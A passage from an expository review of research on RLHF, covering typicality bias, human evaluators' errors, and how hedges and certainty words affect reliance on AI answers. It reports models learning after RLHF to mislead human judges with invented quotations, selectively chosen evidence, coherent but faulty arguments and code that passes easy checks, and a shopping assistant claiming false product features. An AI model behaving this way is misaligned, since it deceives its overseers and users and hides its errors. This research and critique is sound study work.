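For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once, with an instruction to vary them, increased variety, but instruct models still varied less than base models.

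Stories can differ from each other and still each be predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for a story to which it would give a probability below 10%, a request similar to one version of the verbalized sampling prompt. An outside model found the new stories no less predictable than ordinary ones. They tended towards melodrama, with apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be what a base model would predict in a story.

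### Likelihood and judged quality

More likely text is often better, but only up to a point. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), 146 crowd workers rated 100 passages of varying likelihood under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Ratings rose with log probability until about −58 and then fell. For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log probability of −229 was a string of garbled names, one at −86 was a reasonable sentence, and one at −23 repeated the prompt.

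Yoshida (2023) argues in *Making the Most of your Model* that the most likely text can be poor even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but almost every sequence one sees has around 60. Similarly, people rarely choose the most expected word at every point. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) found that high-quality text is about as surprising under the model's probabilities as text sampled from the model is on average, like the sequences with around 60 heads. Raising the coin's two probabilities to an exponent of 6 and rescaling them to sum to 1 would make it land heads 92% of the time.

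This curve suggests another reading of the HelpSteer result. If most of the answers were on the curve's rising side, a positive $\alpha$ would partly reflect real quality. The harm would come from extending the trend past the peak, because the bonus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps rewarding higher likelihood after quality has begun to fall.

The best level of predictability also depends on the kind of text. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that in about a third of the many model and dataset combinations it examined, the quality of human writing peaked at a level of surprise well above average, then declined as surprise increased further. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), people rated human text 3.26 out of 5 on average, and text from beam search, which looks for highly likely text, 2.00.

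Making a model less predictable doesn't reliably improve its writing either. Nik Khah and Bahreini raised Zephyr's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 and then scored four pairs of stories from 1 to 5 for coherence, without knowing which temperature had produced each story. The stories written at 1.0 all scored 5, while those written at 1.3 scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. One of the 1.3 stories contradicted itself about a river missing from a map, first describing it as not having existed for centuries and then, a paragraph later, as having been erased.

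The relation can also reverse when one compares large samples from a model after preference training. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the same RLHF solution, in which an answer's log probability after training is

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

In a large sample of answers, the average of the left side is nearly fixed. A sample with a higher average log probability under the starting model must therefore have a lower average reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reward falls by 0.1 points for each extra unit of log probability. A negative relation between log probability and reward across such samples would not disprove typicality bias, because it can occur even if raters prefer the more typical answer in individual pairs.

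### Predictability and truth

The log probability of an answer depends on both its content and its wording. "Of the Australia, capital it is Canberra" is true, but a base model would probably assign it a lower probability than "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Raters who favour typical text may therefore prefer a false answer only because of its wording.

If two answers are worded equally well, typicality favours the claim that appears more often in the training text. Sharpening with an exponent of 6 would raise the probability of "Canberra" from 80% to 99.98%, which almost eliminates the error. But if 60% of texts repeated a misconception and 40% gave the correct answer, the same sharpening would raise the probability of the misconception to 92%.

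When a model has no information, sharpening can make an arbitrary guess look like knowledge. Suppose it has none about someone's birthday and gives 1 January a probability of about 0.5%, twice that of any other date. Sharpening with an exponent of 6 would make it answer 1 January 15% of the time, whoever the person was.

More accurate models can still be biased towards common answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on multiple-choice questions. The largest had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest and was much more accurate, but the bias towards popular options remained strong at every size.

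Raters could counteract typicality by rewarding truth, and a weak penalty would amplify that preference too. In the misconception example, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the correct answer would need a lead of only 0.24 points in true usefulness to become as likely as the false one. Raters would provide that lead if they chose the correct answer 56% of the time when both were equally typical, but they would have to notice which answer was false.

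## Human error in judging answers before and after RLHF

RLHF could make false answers harder for raters to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' answers before and after RLHF, on tasks with known right answers, and counted the judges' mistakes. The models hardly became more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers far more often after RLHF. Other researchers later found that most of the text the questions were about was withheld during training for the reading task, so it is disputed how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF.

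### Correctness, human judgement and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- True correctness, $R^*$, is what developers want. Finding it out usually takes experts with plenty of time.
- Human judgement, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what one person decides in limited time.
- The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic stand-in for human judgement, usually a reward model, because asking people about every answer during training would cost too much.

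A model can raise $R^{\text{train}}$ by getting more answers right or by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Earlier studies mostly found exploits that people spot at once, such as barely readable summaries that score well on an automatic measure. Wen's team expected exploits that are harder to notice. Since $R^{\text{train}}$ imitates human judgement, it should share some human weaknesses, so a flawed argument that the reward model scores highly may also convince a person. They call this "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because nobody prompts the model to mislead or trains it on misleading examples.

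### Reading and programming tasks

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. They gave Llama-2-7B a short round of SFT, then trained it with PPO using one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments for answers to such questions, and the general one on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

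The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes all of a problem's tests. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B but had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers gave the model one point when its program passed the problem's two easiest APPS tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and evaluators' verdicts.

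Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but dropped the rest after a trial round for low accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

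Evaluators stated how confident they were that an output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Anything above 50% counted as approval, and "not sure" counted as rejection. The measures were:

- Correctness is the share of outputs that are right.
- Approval is the share that evaluators approve.
- The error rate is the share on which the evaluator's verdict is mistaken, either because they approve a wrong output or because they reject a right one.
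- The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve. The researchers calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so that a change in the mix of questions could not affect it.

Each task used 250 questions. Both versions of the model were right on 100 of them, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. The researchers reweighted the results to match the full dataset, but each false positive rate is based on only about 100 questions.

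### Approval, errors and false positives

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setting. If it did not change at all, the first two rows are enough to work out where the extra approvals went. Approving one more wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while approving one more right output raises approval and lowers the error rate. So the share of outputs that were wrong and approved grew by half the sum of the two changes, and the share that were right and approved grew by half the difference:

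| | Wrong and approved | Right and approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +8.4 points | +1.0 points |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +10.8 points | −4.8 points |
| Programming | +14.4 points | −0.1 points |

In programming, almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators also approved fewer right answers than before. Their error rate of 58.5% was worse than tossing a coin, partly because the scoring counted evaluators as mistaken when they were unsure about a right answer.

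Evaluators were unreliable judges of answers about the reading passages even before RLHF. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,750 words, so reading all of it in three minutes would require a speed of 1,250 words a minute, several times the normal rate. Evaluators therefore had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument.

The error rate rose for most evaluators after RLHF: 76% with the general reward model, 71% with the task-specific one and 90% in programming. All three increases were statistically significant, though only barely in programming, which had just ten evaluators ($p = 0.049$). Evaluators spent at least as much time on answers written after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and their time on programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds.

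On the reading task, evaluators also marked more wrong answers as right with 100% confidence. The payment scheme weakens this finding. On the programming task, a correct verdict earned \$9 at full confidence and \$4 at 75%, a wrong one earned \$1 or \$2 respectively, and "not sure" earned \$2. Anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being right would earn most, on average, by claiming full confidence. On the reading task, evaluators earned \$3 for a correct verdict and \$1.50 otherwise, whatever their confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities.

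### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the inventions became more convincing. Before RLHF, some of its evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. In one case after RLHF, the model wrongly claimed that redirecting funds to open-access journals would bring publishers more money, and it supported the claim with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics" pointed to that answer.

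After RLHF, the model also chose real passages that made its wrong answers more convincing. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a story, were robots or aliens. The models before and after RLHF both wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story in support. The evaluator objected that the pre-RLHF model's quotation didn't rule out robots, but accepted the post-RLHF model's evidence. Checking that a quotation appears in the text doesn't expose a wrong answer when the model has left out the part that contradicts it.

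Arguments for wrong answers also became more coherent after RLHF. The earlier model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the error. After RLHF, the arguments supported one option throughout, and their faulty reasoning steps were harder to find. An evaluator who looked for self-contradictions as a sign of error therefore found fewer of them, although the answers were not correct more often.

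After RLHF, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. On one problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58.1% of the official tests and the one written afterwards passed 32.6%. The first program's structure was clear enough for the evaluator to see that it had missed a condition, but the second passed all three tests that the evaluator wrote. Training rewarded programs that handle easy inputs, and evaluators wrote tests with easy inputs. This explains the result more simply than Wen and colleagues' suggestion that the model may have learned to predict evaluators' tests.

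Wen and colleagues measured the change in program structure but gave only selected examples of the changes in arguments. The examples show ways an answer can mislead, but not how much each way contributed to the rise in false positives.

### Training on correctness alone

As a control, the researchers repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in $R^{\text{train}}$, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

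The control is less confounded for programming, where evaluators also became better calibrated. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not improve the arguments. Evaluators found them unconvincing and often chose "not sure". That answer counts as a rejection, so it keeps the false positive rate down even when the evaluator hasn't found an error.

Training a model to give correct answers can make those answers harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding them only for correct final answers, not for persuading anyone. The solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling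 right solutions from wrong ones.

Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded solutions that were correct and that a much smaller model could recognize as correct. People judged these solutions about as accurately as those from before training, but the model solved fewer problems than it did with the correctness reward alone. The researchers also trained the model to write wrong solutions that would fool the small model, and people got worse at catching them as training went on. This last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it supports Wen's assumption that a trick learned against an automatic judge can also work on people.

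### Missing passages in the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the reading experiment. Using the original code and the general reward model, they reproduced the training result, in which the reward model's scores rose while correctness fell somewhat. They also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

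The reason was in the code, which cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. Neither reward model received any of the passage, and both scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission or mention the shortened passages.

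This changes what the reading experiment tested. When the model can't determine the correct answer and the reward model can't check the answer it gives, training can improve little except how convincing the argument sounds.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, and gave the reward model a new prompt with a system for marking quotations that matched the story word for word. Correctness now rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF.

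When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passages again, correctness stayed close to chance and no longer fell. They conclude that the original decline is fragile, since it disappeared with a different model and prompts. However, a rising reward with flat correctness would also fit Wen's hypothesis. The comparison does show that most of the gain in correctness came from access to the passages.

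Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human evaluation, so the main measurement remains untested. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make its remaining errors more convincing. If evaluators approved 70% of those errors, as they did after the original training, about 20% of all outputs would be both wrong and approved. For a model that is right 49% of the time and whose errors people approve 47% of the time, the share is 24%. People would therefore accept slightly fewer wrong answers overall, even though each wrong answer would be much harder to catch.

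The programming task has a milder version of the same problem, so its result is less compromised than the other task's. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they doubt that truncation explains most of the effect found in it.

The original researchers' reply appears in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They say they deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate flawed supervision, and point out that they never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. Withholding the passage from the reward model was meant to represent raters who have no time to check a long text. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't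 afford to train on long texts.

The argument about raters is partly right, since people with three minutes can't read the whole passage. But they can look up a quotation, which the reward models could not do, and the judges in the earlier studies that Wen's team cites had aids such as verified quotations. The argument also doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would let it read the text.

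The flawed design does resemble the ordinary situation in which someone asks about an obscure birthday that the model may not know and the reward model may be unable to check. The reading result may apply better to such questions than to reading comprehension.

### How far the result applies to deployed assistants

In a related experiment, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant that could see each product's features and prices. The customer, played by a larger language model, could learn the features only by asking, and rated the conversation before finding out whether the purchase was suitable. As RLHF went on, customer satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When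 the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation, training raised both satisfaction and value.

So a model can learn to make false claims even when it has the correct information, if raters can't see that information. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that after RLHF more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, while misleading language became more common in a marketplace test, including paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Neither result replicates Wen's, because the raters in the training by Liang and colleagues were simulated and had no means of checking answers, whereas Wen's evaluators had the passage or could run the program.

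Wen's models had about seven billion parameters, and each was trained on a single task with a single reward. Larger models get more answers right, so people have fewer errors to accept, but these models may also produce more convincing arguments for the errors that remain. Developers also combine many kinds of training. In programming, they can reward a model for passing a full set of tests, as in Wen's control. A reward based on the two easiest tests is unusually narrow.

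The time limits are realistic for raters, since the crowd workers in the experiments by Hosking's team had even less time. The limits are less realistic for a programmer who will maintain the code, or for anyone with a strong reason to get the answer right. But Wen's evaluators were experienced, were paid more for correct verdicts, and had passed a trial round that removed people who simply agreed with the model, so casual users might accept more wrong answers.

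Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they dispute how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, where hired raters supply the judgements. Measuring it would require repeating Wen's human evaluation with a model and a reward model that could both read the whole passage during training.

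## Hedges, certainty words and accuracy

Wen's evaluators accepted many wrong answers because they had too little time to check everything. Hedges could have helped them choose what to check, provided the model hedged mostly on its wrong answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the wording of models' answers followed their accuracy in 2023, and how people responded to that wording.

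### Wording and error rates in earlier models

Nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families answered 284 four-option MMLU questions. When prompted only for an answer, they included a hedge or a certainty word in 5% of replies. The share rose to 16% when they were prompted for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65% when they were prompted to express their certainty. Across these longer prompts, 20% of replies contained certainty words such as "I'm 100% certain" and 14% contained hedges.

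Answers with certainty words were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, while random guessing would have been right 25%. The wording therefore carried some information, but anyone who took "I'm certain" literally would have been wrong almost half the time. These rates come from nine models that are all long out of date.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models from 2024. They report the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. A model that makes many mistakes will have a high share however it words them, so one has to compare it with the model's overall error rate. These are the figures for English:

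| Model | Wrong, all answers (baseline) | Wrong, strongly worded answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 38% |

GPT-4o's strong wording was a modest sign of a better answer. The Llama models' wording told a reader almost nothing.

### How people respond to the wording

Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States about the capitals of little-known countries. An AI agent gave only the start of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and participants chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on nearly 90% of openings with certainty words, nearly 90% of plain openings such as "The answer is", and about 10% of openings with hedges. A model that seldom hedges therefore sounds certain most of the time, even if it never uses a certainty word.

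In further experiments, new participants saw complete answers over 50 rounds and got feedback after each one. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one cost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing. When Marvin hedged on every wrong answer and on no right ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. (The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which raises such figures.)

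Another group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They relied on 81% of the confident answers in those rounds, although only 66% were right. This was a sensible strategy, though Zhou and colleagues call it overreliance, because relying on a confident answer earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, compared with zero for looking it up. Someone who followed the wording every time would have chosen correctly in 15 of the 20 rounds, or 75%, and participants averaged 76%.

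The lasting effect is stronger evidence of harm. Although Marvin's wording was completely reliable in the remaining 30 rounds, this group chose correctly only 86% of the time. A third group, which had seen five correct but hedged answers instead, recovered to 98%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only about 25 people, but the result suggests that people forgive needless caution more easily than false certainty.

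### Bias against hedges in preference data

RLHF may be one reason the models of 2023 hedged so little. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the RLHF versions used more certainty words than hedges, while the earlier versions did the opposite. Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. So a text with a hedge was the preferred one about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if hedging made no difference.

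Certainty words were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72% in preferred texts). Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against hedges, not in favour of certainty words. This fits the experiment by Hosking's team, in which a cautious tone lowered quality scores more than an assertive tone raised them. However, the texts in a pair differed in more than their hedges, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were less informative.

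The reward model's preference was much stronger than the preference in its training data. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings with certainty words and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the logistic formula for reward models, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would be preferred 99.7% of the time. The researchers scored only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so these results may not reflect how the model scores complete replies.

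*One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same bias with answers included. Every reward model it tested scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training against such a reward model would discourage hedges even on wrong answers, much as the reward models that Leng's team tested encouraged high confidence scores. The paper also describes a way to reduce this bias, which made the reward models favour hedges more, especially on wrong answers.

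### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was 80% sure of an answer, users could learn to read the word that way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 datasets.

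They told each model to answer briefly and to hedge when it was uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. One language model then picked out the hedges. To measure the confidence behind a sentence, the researchers sampled 20 more replies to the same question and had another language model judge whether each one agreed with the sentence. A contradiction counts as 1, an unclear case as 0.5 and agreement as 0, and the confidence is one minus the average. If 14 replies agree, 4 contradict the sentence and 2 are unclear, the confidence is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The internal confidence of a hedge $E$ on a dataset is the average over the $S$ sentences that contain it:

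$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\text{containing}\,E} \text{conf}(s)$$

This is a form of sampled confidence, not a measure of accuracy. These are some of the values for Qwen3-32B:

| Hedge | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | PopQA (facts about people and works) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | MMLU (exam questions) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
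| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The confidence that accompanies a hedge depends more on the dataset than on the word. "Possibly" in an answer about school science goes with much higher confidence than "probably" in an answer about an obscure fact. If a model chose its hedges at random, every hedge would have the average confidence of the dataset. The values for "probably" and "likely" come close to this pattern, but "possibly" goes with lower confidence on every dataset shown.

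To measure stability, Liu and Cohan took a hedge's average confidence from one set of questions and used it to predict the confidence of new sentences containing that hedge. They also ranked the hedges by confidence on each dataset and calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The first ranking included sentences without a hedge as if they had a hedge of their own:

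| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Ranking agreement, with plain sentences | Ranking agreement, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

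Predictions were worse on other datasets for all 13 models. For 11 of them, agreement between rankings also fell when the researchers left out plain sentences. So for most models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it contains. Even that signal can fail, as in GPT-5's answers on SciQ, where "most likely" had an internal confidence of 0.81 and plain sentences only 0.74.

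Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but this was partly because its hedges all corresponded to similar levels of confidence. Within a dataset, these levels typically varied by only about 8% of their average. In general, larger models used each hedge more consistently but distinguished less between hedges. Telling a model that it had excellent awareness of its own uncertainty further reduced the differences between hedges.

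The measure may overstate the confidence behind vague sentences, because it is hard to contradict a claim that something "may" be true. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning where they could and tested only short answers in English. But *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reached a similar result using accuracy instead of agreement between replies. It scored each hedge or certainty word by the share of answers containing it that were right. That share also changed considerably between datasets, along with the model's overall accuracy.

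### Medical answers with and without hedges

Even an imprecise hedge might make readers more careful. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They kept 404 participants from the United States after excluding 38% of the original responses under rules set in advance.

Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant. These answers were adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were correct. One group saw no hedged answers, while the other two saw hedges on half the answers, chosen at random. The hedge was a first-person opening for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and an impersonal opening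 for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The rest of the answer stayed the same.

| | No AI | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| Intention to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
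| Participants' final accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

(The group without AI never saw the AI's answers, so its 58.4% is how often people reached the same answer by themselves.)

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI, confidence in its answers and the intention to use it, and they raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges had no significant effects, but the two kinds of hedge differed significantly only in the intention to use the AI. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that first-person hedges prevent errors, but weaker evidence that they prevent more errors than impersonal hedges do.

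To see whether the hedges reduced overreliance, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got wrong from those it got right. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The figures are participants' final accuracy:

| | AI's answer wrong | AI's answer right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| AI that never hedges | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 32.8% | 94.8% |
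| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 48.0% | 83.1% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 52.0% | 89.2% |

When the AI answered a yes-or-no question wrongly, participants gave the same wrong answer 67% of the time if the AI never hedged, 52% if it hedged impersonally and 48% if it hedged in the first person. Hedges reduced overreliance, but people without AI still did much better on these questions.

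First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, about 11 points more often than people whose AI never hedged. The impersonal group showed no such difference. A general loss of trust in the assistant would explain the first-person group's higher accuracy on these questions and fit its lower intention to use the assistant.

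### When a hedge helps

Because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, participants couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. The hedges could still raise participants' accuracy because the assistant was wrong half the time, so almost any extra checking helped. Hedge placement matters much more with a more accurate model.

Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and hedges on 30 of the 100. A reader looks up every hedged answer and accepts the rest. The benefit depends on how the hedges divide between right and wrong answers:

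| Hedges on the 20 wrong answers | Hedges on the 80 right answers | Right among hedged answers | Right among other answers | Errors found in 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (60%) | 18 (22.5%) | 60% | 89% | 12 |
| 6 (30%) | 24 (30%) | 80% | 80% | 6 |
| 3 (15%) | 27 (34%) | 90% | 76% | 3 |

When the model hedges on right and wrong answers at the same rate, the reader finds six errors, as many as one would expect from checking 30 answers at random. Hedges direct the reader to errors only when the rate is higher on wrong answers. If it is lower, the reader would do better to ignore them. In terms of odds,

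$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hedge})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{hedge})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{right})}$$

so a hedge changes the odds only if the last fraction differs from 1. When 60% of wrong answers and 22.5% of right ones have a hedge, the fraction is 2.67, and a hedge raises the odds of an error from 1 to 4 to 2 to 3.

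In practice, readers don't look up every hedged answer, and they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. In Kim's study, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same for other systems, first-person hedges placed at random would lower users' accuracy overall once a system was right more than 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, with a gain of 15.2 points and a loss of 11.7, the threshold would be 57%. Both thresholds are imprecise because they rest on an exploratory analysis of eight questions. But many models now exceed them on everyday questions, so hedging at random would probably make their users less accurate.

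### The case against frequent hedging

Hedging a right answer gives readers a reason to reject it. In the impersonal group, hedges on right answers lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. They also took longer over hedged answers, 2.23 minutes compared with 1.84. Zhou's participants also rejected many right answers that Marvin hedged, and chose correctly in only 66% of those early rounds.

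A hedge also loses its meaning if it appears on every answer. If a model hedged on all 100 answers in the example, readers would learn only that 80% of them were right, which they might already know. They may then treat hedges as a formality. Some of Kim's participants already thought the assistant hedged to avoid liability or because its makers had restricted medical advice. Readers who think this have little reason to check a hedged answer more carefully than any other.

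Japanese offers some evidence that readers discount common hedges. When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for hedges and certainty words, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak ones such as "I think", a much larger share than in English. But bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Hedging is also more common in ordinary Japanese, so speakers may have learned to discount it before they used a language model. The study doesn't show that the same would happen in English if models hedged more.

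Other ways of showing uncertainty can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations between claims reduced how often people followed links or searched the web. The researchers suggest that people may rely on the display in place of checking for themselves. (Experiments like these isolate one cue at a time, whereas real conversations mix many, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes; a later section looks at real chats.)

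Removing all hedges would not solve the problem, because people treat plain statements as certain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models should hedge without being asked and make plain statements only when they are confident. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that dividing answers into hedged and plain is more realistic for current models than using a scale from "possibly" to "probably". Developers would still have to check, for each kind of question, that the model hedges wrong answers more often than correct ones.

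## Explanations and the detection of wrong answers

Readers can judge an answer by its explanation as well as by its hedges. An explanation may make an answer seem true just because it is easy to follow. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for the ease with which people take in information. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported an experiment in which people saw statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance.

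Something similar could happen with AI answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people who don't engage closely with an explanation may rely on its fluency or on superficial signs of expertise. But the fluency of an AI answer comes from its wording, not its colour, and a fluent explanation usually also adds reasons, length and structure, any of which could convince a reader on its own. The experiments described here varied the presence, argument, length or layout of an explanation. None of those with human readers changed only how smoothly the text read, so they don't measure the effect of fluency itself.

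### Explanations of answers that readers can't check

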